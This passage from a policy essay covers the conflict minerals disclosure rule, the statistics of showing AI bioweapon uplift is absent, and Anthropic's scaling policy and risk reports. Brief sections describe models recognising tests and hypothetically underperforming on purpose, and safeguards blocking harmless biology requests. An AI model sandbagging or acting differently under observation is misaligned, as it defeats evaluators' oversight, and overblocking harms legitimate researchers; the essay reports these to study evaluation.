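The time limit on "undeterminable" was never tested. The National Association of Manufacturers had sued, and in April 2014, weeks before the first filings were due, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the rule but not the descriptions, holding that the government could not make a company say that its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". SEC staff then told companies that they did not have to use any of the three phrases.

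That July the full court decided, in a case about meat labels, that the relaxed standard for factual disclosures covers more than correcting misleading advertisements. The SEC and Amnesty International asked for the minerals case to be reheard because of that decision, according to Arnold & Porter's *DC Circuit Reaffirms Its Decision on SEC's Conflict Minerals Rule* (2015). In the D.C. Circuit's *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), two of the three judges kept their earlier view and Judge Srinivasan dissented. The majority also thought the phrase would not materially help reduce conflict in central Africa, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *DC Circuit Reaffirms that Disclosure Requirement Violates First Amendment*. The rest of the rule survived, including the duty to investigate.

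The phrase was literally true of a company that had looked and didn't know. But most readers would take it as an accusation, and it didn't distinguish companies that had found a problem from those that couldn't tell. The court's objection is therefore fair. But if regulators choose wording mild enough to be fair to companies that don't know, it won't hurt those companies, so it gives them no reason to find out.

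A company must still pay for an independent audit if it calls its products "DRC conflict free," but not if it makes no such claim. None of the 100 companies in GAO's 2023 sample made the claim. GAO found seven audits among all 1,017 filings that year, down from 19 in 2016.

### Costs, enforcement and the effect in Congo

In a letter of 2 June 2026, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end the rule, or at least revise or waive it. The letter cites a 2015 estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours trying to comply. That averages about $540,000 and 4,500 hours for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014. The letter's signatories want the rule ended, and because the estimate comes from the first round of filings, it will include the cost of setting up systems that companies have since reused.

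Enforcement has been weak since April 2017, when SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skip the due diligence and the report on it. The statement, which doesn't bind the commissioners, still stood in 2026, and companies still had to file a basic disclosure by 1 June, according to Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*. Some companies have probably stopped filing because they expect no penalty. Most have continued the due diligence anyway, and people in the industry told GAO this was partly because companies feared losing customers.

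Other buyers found it simpler to avoid the region. A Rwandan minister told Congress in 2015 that the result was an "Africa-free" market rather than a conflict-free one. One study that GAO cites found 42 to 51 per cent fewer workers at the tantalum, tin and tungsten mines that researchers visited. GAO's own analysis found no reduction in violence. In the average affected territory with gold mines, the chance of a violent event in a given month rose by 43 to 95 per cent, perhaps because gold is easier to smuggle and armed groups moved towards it.

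It is hard to say how much of the harm in these estimates came from the American reporting requirements. GAO counted from the law's passage in 2010, and it defined the affected territories partly by where Congo's president banned mining between September 2010 and March 2011. That ban directly put miners out of work. The SEC also objected to parts of GAO's method, and GAO says the changes it made in response did not materially alter its findings.

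### Where cheaper proof was enough

Both laws made proof cheaper by having one party do the expensive work once for many firms. California's scientists calculated a dose that any firm could use, and auditors visited a smelter on behalf of all its customers. Firms still made the cautious declaration because it cost even less. A Californian garage owner can put up a sign for a few dollars, and a manufacturer can report that it doesn't know where its tin came from.

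Firms used the cheaper proof when their customers cared about the result. Some electronics companies require their smelters to pass the audit, and some consumer brands reformulate their products to get below California's limit. To get the same from other firms, a regulator has to make the cautious declaration less attractive. The most obvious way is to require more damning wording, but American courts have now restricted that. The restriction may also matter for laws that make AI developers publish statements about risk. So far, duties to investigate have fared better in court than compelled phrases. The D.C. Circuit left the tracing requirement in place, although the SEC's staff stopped enforcing it.

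## What a negative test result can show about bioweapon uplift

A developer that wants to know whether its model gives uplift has to experiment on people. It gives some of them the model and the others only a search engine, then compares how well the two groups do. Several such experiments in biology have found no statistically significant difference. A developer can use that result to certify that its model lacks the capability only if the experiment was large enough to detect a difference that matters.

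### How many people a test needs

By convention, a difference between two groups is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty. If the difference isn't significant, chance could explain it. In a small study, chance alone can produce large differences, so the study can fail to detect a real effect even when it is large.

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, describe two early studies in which people played attackers and planned the use of a pathogen. Access to a language model did not significantly improve the plans in either study, although experts who had OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures of planning. Pannu and colleagues warn against treating such small studies as definitive.

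A test can also be too easy to reveal uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight participants, some of whom had a version of Claude while the rest had only the internet. The company saw no uplift, but the internet group did surprisingly well on every task, which left the model little room to help. Anthropic concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence either way.

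Suppose that 5 per cent of novices succeed at a task without a model, and researchers want to detect a rise to 10 per cent. They want an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the rise is real. Each group then needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the one-in-twenty convention and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent. The sum is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group.

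A developer could skip the comparison group, give the model to *n* people and see whether anyone succeeds. If each person's chance of success is *p*, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is about 3/*n*. So if 100 novices all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. To bring the upper bound down to 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 people to try and all fail.

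Even that bound allows for one success if 1,000 people try. The bound also holds only if the 3,000 trials are independent. A developer that asks a model the same question 3,000 times learns very little about how it would answer other questions.

### Testing for a margin

An ordinary significance test assumes that the model makes no difference unless the data show otherwise. An equivalence test instead assumes that the model raises success by at least some stated margin, and the model passes only if the data rule that out. Researchers calculate a confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data, and check that it stays within the margin. For uplift, only the upper end of the interval matters, and statisticians call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test.

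A small, noisy study has a wide confidence interval, so it will usually find no significant difference and seem to show that the model provides no uplift. But the same study will fail an equivalence test. The choice of test therefore determines who bears the burden of proof, much as the wording of Proposition 65 does in California.

The table shows how many people each kind of study needs if 5 per cent of novices succeed unaided. The last two rows assume the model makes no difference.

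| What the study should do, with an 80% chance of success | People in each group |
|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 5% to 10% | about 430 |
| Detect a rise from 5% to 6% | about 8,150 |
| Show that any rise is below 5 percentage points | about 235 |
| Show that any rise is below 1 percentage point | about 5,900 |

A well-funded team could prove that uplift is below five points, but proving that it is below one point would take a larger study than anyone has run on this question. Someone therefore has to decide how much uplift is tolerable, and most developers have not published a figure.

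*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 527 people with a little relevant education wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used Amazon's unreleased model. The team called uplift "material" only if the difference in grades was statistically significant and at least 10 per cent of the grading scale, both when participants wrote a plan from scratch and when they improved an existing one. Only radiological plans met this threshold. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model, which no longer met it.

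Stating the margin in advance was progress, but Amazon's rule applies it in the opposite direction from an equivalence test. A large but uncertain difference fails the significance condition and counts as no material uplift, so a noisier study is more likely to clear the model. The results of the biology part, which had 139 participants, might also satisfy an equivalence test, but the finding of no material uplift doesn't establish that by itself.

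### The wet-lab trial of 2025

Planning an attack on paper is much easier than working in a laboratory. The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a trial by the research group Active Site, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). The group recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

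The participants spent 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus, and measure RNA. Nobody taught the participants the methods, and they had to work out which materials to request. The staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used a model.

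Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of the three central tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters, or with multiplying it by 2.6. For the difference between the two rates, the published counts give an interval from roughly 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better.

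The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not raise novices' success by 15 percentage points, but it can't exclude a rise from 5 to 10 per cent. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

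Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and the difference was significant. The researchers also split the later tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

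Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, it uses far more of the data and puts the chance of some benefit at about 86 per cent. The results suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help, but that eight weeks with them did not turn many into competent virologists.

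Whether an upper limit of 2.6 is reassuring depends on the margin. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. On that estimate, the trial ruled out an amount of uplift that would matter a great deal. But a margin for uplift has to rest on judgements like this one, whereas food regulators can base a reference dose on thousands of measured reactions. Forecasters also predicted the trial's results poorly, having expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the group with models to complete the central tasks.

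### What the trial cost, and how soon it aged

The trial's last session took place on 22 August 2025, and the results appeared on 18 February 2026. The AI testing organisation METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti helped lead the trial, says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a paper on a smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also reports that such studies can take months to plan and run.

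Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants received two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in the trial's last weeks. By the time the results appeared, Google had released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, and no participant had used either model.

Delay is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 430 people in each group might cost $10.7 million, but probably less, because METR describes most of the costs as fixed. A developer usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and if it waited a year for a certificate, few customers would still want the model. The cost of testing, *K* in the decision rule *D* > *K*/*q* + *mL*, therefore consists mostly of delay.

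METR proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year, with several models in each, and using them to check the quick tests that developers run on every release. This seems sensible for a model the developer hosts, because the developer can tighten the safeguards if a later trial shows dangerous uplift, but it doesn't work for a release the developer can't take back.

*Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) points out that waiting for the strongest evidence also has a downside. Where safeguards work, a developer can install them now and use the trial to decide whether to keep them.

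### Other reasons to doubt a clean result

A larger trial would narrow the interval, but it would not show whether the researchers had tested the right thing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of a right answer. A developer would report large uplift if it ran only this study, but no statistically significant uplift if it ran only the wet-lab trial.

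The wet-lab trial is only a proxy, and it could err in either direction. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and let participants tackle the tasks separately, which spared them some of the hardest parts of a real project. But a determined attacker might persist for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

A benchmark is saturated when models score so highly that it no longer separates them. In June 2025 Ho and Berg reviewed what eight developers had published about their biology tests. Benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Two of the three most widely used benchmarks were largely saturated. The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix failed experiments. Four developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about whether they tested for biological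 risk. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could help amateurs make a weapon, but that nobody could rule it out.

Since then, the quick tests have become even less informative. SecureBio, which develops several of them, reported that one unreleased model outscored every expert in its comparison. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although a set of harder ones still distinguishes between models. Recent models have made most of their gains on those harder tasks. Ho and Berg had also asked for physical trials with novices, and the Active Site trial has since provided one, though with models that are now more than a year old.

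A trial with human participants measures what they managed to get out of the model, which may be much less than it can do. In the wet-lab trial, 40 per cent of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment can help a model diagnose it. Everyone had four hours of general training in using AI. More training might have helped, but the trial offers no direct evidence of this, because people who used the models heavily did no better at cell culture than those who used them little. A developer that wants to certify that its model lacks dangerous capabilities would need to repeat the trial with people who are good at using models, since some attackers will be.

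Other people can make a model more useful after its developer has tested it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how AI agents can now do some biological design work on their own, using specialised software that once required an expert. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can also restore abilities that a developer deliberately left out. Pannu and colleagues give the example of an academic group that excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data for its genome model. Within a few weeks, other scientists had fine-tuned the public model on data from such viruses. A developer can test for this before release by fine-tuning its own model for harm, but it can't test the model with tools that don't exist yet.

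Some models now write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 did this so often that the testing firm Apollo Research concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developer intends. A model that behaves better under observation could also perform worse on purpose. As a hypothetical example, if a model recognises a test in nine runs out of ten and holds back each time, only 300 of 3,000 failures are evidence of its ability, and the upper bound on its success rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

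Trials with human participants are probably less vulnerable to a model hiding its ability. A model that helps a student with cell culture gets much the same questions as it would in ordinary use. To hide its ability, it would have to give dozens of people subtly bad advice for weeks, and researchers could look for that in the transcripts.

Outsiders can't judge a negative result unless they know what would have counted as a positive one. Ho and Berg describe a trial in which Anthropic set the danger level at five times a baseline score of 25 per cent, or 125 per cent, without saying whether a score could exceed 100 per cent. Developers have a fair reason to keep a grading scheme secret if it lists the steps to a weapon, but publishing the range of possible scores wouldn't reveal those steps. A developer that never publishes its threshold could also move it after seeing the result. Reporting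 remains patchy. According to Gupta and colleagues, the team that proposed the STREAM reporting standard found that no developer's report on a model met all of its criteria.

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. In the consensus they published in July, they said that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. They also noted that several developers' tests no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and called for more uplift studies and practical thresholds to go with them. They are right if ruling out a capability means proving that it is entirely absent, which no finite test could do. But a developer can still make a narrower claim, for example that novices who used a particular set of models for eight weeks did not become five times as likely to succeed.

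### Arguing for absence without an uplift trial

A developer may reply that it can show in other ways that its model lacks the capability. The easiest evidence to gather is the model's clear failure on a simple task that any weapon-maker would have to complete. METR says that companies relied on this kind of evidence until about 2025, while their models still did worse than experts on biology benchmarks.

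Leading models now outperform experts on most of those benchmarks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on problems that require both biology and programming, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. One of OpenAI's smaller models also wrote and ran a procedure that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. Developers can look for harder prerequisites that models still fail. The tasks that Ellison and colleagues found informative are candidates, but models are improving fastest on those tasks.

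Some people argue instead from the novice's lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing and find hard to put into words. Laboratory work depends on this skill, and a model that can only talk may not be able to supply it. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The wet-lab trial partly supports this claim, since more than half of the novices without any AI learned to keep human cells alive.

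*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) weakens the argument further by re-examining the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the same trial's DNA assembly task. Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

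Much of the failure therefore came from choices made before manual skill mattered, and a model could have made those choices on a computer. If better advice had led all 60 people to choose correctly and the same 41 per cent had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the more careful experimenters. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Anyone who cites the 2025 trial as evidence about a current model has to explain why better advice would not have changed the result.

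Another way to avoid a full trial is to compare the new model with one that is already public. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small study that did this. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, using either the developer's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, which was already public. Nobody carried out the plans. If Beam gives no more help than Kimi K3, releasing Beam adds little danger, because an attacker could use Kimi K3 anyway.

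This argument can justify a release, but it doesn't show that the capability is absent. If the older model gives real uplift, a new model that only matches it does too. A small study can also miss a modest improvement. If each of ten successive models gives 10 per cent more help than the one before, every comparison may find no significant difference, yet the tenth gives about 2.6 times as much help as the starting model. Developers could prevent this by always comparing with the same older model, preferably one that has been through a wet-lab trial. The comparison would then eventually show a significant difference.

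The most systematic version of the reply is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that releasing a system will not create an unacceptable risk. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) explains how to base one on a model's inability to cause the harm. The paper is about AI systems that might manipulate a company's own staff, but the same structure applies to biology. The developer lists the abilities that the harm requires, tries hard to elicit each one, and shows that the model consistently fails at the whole task or lacks something the task requires.

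A safety case can combine several pieces of weak evidence, so no single benchmark or trial has to establish the conclusion, and a critic can see which step to attack. But the pieces of evidence tend to fail together. A more capable model passes the prerequisite tests, overtakes the older model in the comparison and gives novices better advice at about the same time. Dassanayake and colleagues expect inability arguments to fail as systems advance, perhaps suddenly. A developer must then argue that its safeguards will prevent harm that the model could otherwise contribute to. A precautionary declaration with attached duties requires much the same argument.

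## Anthropic: from ruling out a threshold to publishing risk reports

Before May 2025, Anthropic concluded that every model it released was too weak to need its stricter safeguards. That month, it could not rule out that a new model needed them, so it released the model with those safeguards in place. Nine months later it rewrote its policy, partly because it no longer expected tests to settle such questions.

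### The rule of 2024 and 2025

The first version of the company's policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Ordinary models came under ASL-2. A model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities would need ASL-3, which added protection against misuse and theft of its trained parameters. Anthropic chose its tests in advance and tried to build in a sixfold buffer, so that a test would give warning well before further scaling pushed a model past the threshold.

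In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed tests. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff now had to make an "affirmative case" that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. If they could not, even if only because they were unsure, the model needed the stricter safeguards.

In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) also admitted to faults in its first year of testing. Some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts, and the tests in one domain had not been designed around the buffer. The company thought it had probably not underestimated its models badly. But weak elicitation is especially bad under a rule that depends on negative results, because it makes a model look safer than it is.

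SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, responded to the 2024 version by cutting Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5. It objected that the company had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with looser descriptions. Anthropic said that fixed tests can miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. Those are good reasons to change the tests, but they don't answer the complaint about accountability, because an outsider can compare a model with a published pass mark but can't easily check whether it is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

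### Why Opus 4 failed and Sonnet 4 passed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. It had tested both on virology questions, long multi-step biology tasks and attempts to get past companies' screening of DNA orders, and had asked outside experts to probe them. It also ran an uplift trial, which it described in the models' system card, the public report on their tests and risks.

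Each group in the trial had only eight to ten people, who spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and the others could also use a model without its safeguards. Experts graded the plans.

| Help available | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
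| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

The company had earlier calculated that a score at least five times the baseline would mean significant additional risk, and that a score no more than 2.8 times the baseline would keep the risk acceptable. Five times the baseline would have exceeded 100 per cent, so the useful threshold was the lower one, a score of 70 per cent. Opus 4 fell seven points short of that, well within the trial's margin of error, and Sonnet 4 fell 28 points short.

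Anthropic cautioned that such multiples mean little when read to two significant figures or in isolation. It cleared Sonnet 4 based on the tests as a whole, where the model had improved only modestly. The trial alone would have been weak evidence for that decision, because the internet-only score was as uncertain as the others. If the true internet-only score was 15 per cent, which is within its margin of error, Sonnet 4's multiple would also be 2.8.

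Anthropic said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks" was no longer possible for Opus 4. It had not determined that the model had passed the threshold, and it called the stricter safeguards a "precautionary and provisional action". This is close to the logic of an equivalence test and the reverse of Amazon's rule, because Anthropic counted a tolerable but uncertain difference against the model.

Anthropic also still distinguished between models. In October 2025, five months after first declaring that a model might have dangerous capabilities, it released another small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, under ASL-2. It would have had no reason to make that exception if it had given up on testing or found safeguards no burden.

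### What the declaration cost

The safeguards against misuse centre on classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, which run while the model is writing. Slower systems review conversations afterwards, and staff patch new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). The company also described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that no one acting alone can access the model's parameters and a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them.

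On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the attackers it must stop. Previously, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft. That argument is fair if the worry is novices. But a company that sets its own duties can weaken them shortly before they take effect, which a bank reporting to the Treasury can't do.

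In early 2025 Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a version of the classifiers suitable for real use added 23.7 per cent to the computing required and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. A redesign announced in January 2026 added about 1 per cent to the computing required and refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests.

Stronger models then brought broader safeguards with greater drawbacks. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. If a request touches certain topics, an older model answers instead. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned this system conservatively to release the model quickly. It said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure includes cybersecurity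 as well as biology, and it doesn't show how many of the affected requests were harmless.

Two months later the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept the restrictions on virology and toxicology. Apparently most of the original blocks had stopped work that Anthropic was willing to help with. This harmed mainly the biologists, but also Anthropic if they took their work elsewhere.

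Anthropic recovers part of the cost by selling the same model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations can apply for approval to use Mythos, which has looser ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes separate approval programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. Vetting also costs money, but it lets a vaccine laboratory buy help that the company would not give to an anonymous user.

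The safeguards have also failed at times. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report of that month, points to a gap in the classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the gap and revised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. During those months, the company had overestimated how much protection its attached duties provided.

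### Version 3.0 and the "zone of ambiguity"

By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk was low. But the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic (2026) called this the "zone of ambiguity" when it announced version 3.0 of the policy. The wet-lab trial of novices, which the company had supported, did not settle whether the risk was high or low.

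In the decision rule *D* > *K*/*q* + *mL*, *q* is the chance that a model will pass, and it is very small for a developer in this zone. If a test costs 10, the developer spends 20 on testing for each certificate when half of all models pass, and 200 when one in twenty passes. Declaring at once is then cheaper, and it more accurately reflects what the developer knows. Anthropic did declare, and later said it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs".

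The declarations did much less to persuade anyone else. In 2023 the company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals to adopt the safeguards too. Instead it found that its "internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case". A government that hears "we could not rule it out" learns that the tests can no longer show that the model is below the threshold, which would be equally true of a model just below it and one far above it.

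Part of the original plan worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and some companies installed classifiers for biological weapons. Rivals could copy a safeguard without first agreeing on how dangerous the models were.

Anthropic gave two further reasons for the rewrite: US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and the safeguards it had envisioned for later thresholds might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which judged that the highest of its five security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

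Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table gives three of the policy's four thresholds as they stand in version 3.4. The fourth concerns sabotage by AI systems.

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 safeguards or stronger ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
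| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Extend safeguards of at least that strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security at RAND's second-highest level |
| Dramatically speed up AI research | Log and monitor its own AI development, and pursue security and alignment research | Make the argument for state-backed attackers, the developer's own staff and the AI itself |

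The two columns are similar in the first row and very different in the last. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation on known weapons but doesn't guarantee that it will. On AI research, it says it can't guarantee safety on its own.

If Anthropic is about to build a model that crosses the AI research threshold, it still promises to delay the model if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon follow and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also promises to hold back such a model if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Both promises depend on detailed knowledge of rivals, which Anthropic concedes it often won't have.

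Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of making the old pass-or-upgrade decision. Each report must cover what the models can do, how someone might use them to cause a catastrophe, and how well the safeguards work. It must also state whether Anthropic believes it has crossed each threshold, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

### Where the newest models stand on biology

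Anthropic's wording on known weapons has become firmer. In May 2025 it made a precautionary declaration because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had the capability. In September 2026, in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background, a threshold it calls CB-1. The safeguards have stayed in place.

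The doubt is now about a higher threshold, CB-2, which covers new weapons. The company judged "with some uncertainty" that the 5.1 models fall short of it, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. For Opus 4, uncertainty about a threshold had been enough to trigger a higher standard.

Anthropic redefined its CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026. Version 3.0 of the policy had covered AI that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The threshold now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, with damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It includes smaller disasters but requires a more capable model, because a model can help an expert a great deal without being able to replace one. Anthropic says the revision follows the real danger more closely. That may well be right, since the shortage of experts is probably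 what limits such programmes. But the company launched Fable 5 two weeks after the change, which shows why outsiders would like thresholds to be fixed before a model comes near them.

The system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, describes an exercise in which teams used the model on two scientific problems, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. On the bacteriophage problem, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were.

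Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents in detail and often criticises them, agrees that the model has not reached CB-2. But he complains that Anthropic hasn't said what score would have changed its mind, and he describes its judgements about thresholds as ultimately "a function of vibes". The scores do rise from model to model, so the declarations have some connection with evidence. But without a stated margin, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made a judgement because it was cautious or because it was convenient.

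### A threshold met on a forecast

Even before the rewrite, it had become difficult to show that a model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the version then in force, but said that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic therefore had to write a report even when it was unsure about a model, though the promise did not require additional safeguards.

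Under the current policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, with further acceleration likely. Doubling would fit two years of progress into one. If computing and algorithms each improved threefold in a normal year, models' effective scale would grow 3 × 3 = 9 times in that year, and 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year at double pace.

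The company revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. After the July change, a steady overall pace of progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace is not. But the change makes the threshold harder to cross for a company whose AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

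In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report was less firm. Its central estimate was just under two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it "plausible" that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

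Whatever the right answer was, 1.97 is hardly "sufficiently far" from 2. If Anthropic had judged the figure by the standard it used for Opus 4, it would have had to declare in August that it had met the threshold. It did so on 10 November, in an unusual place, an amendment to the prospectus for its upcoming public share sale. Zinner (2026) compared the successive filings in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and found that a week earlier the company had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

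The fear of lawsuits under American securities law, which Grossman described, may explain the choice of document. Anthropic's own policy creates no such risk of lawsuits.

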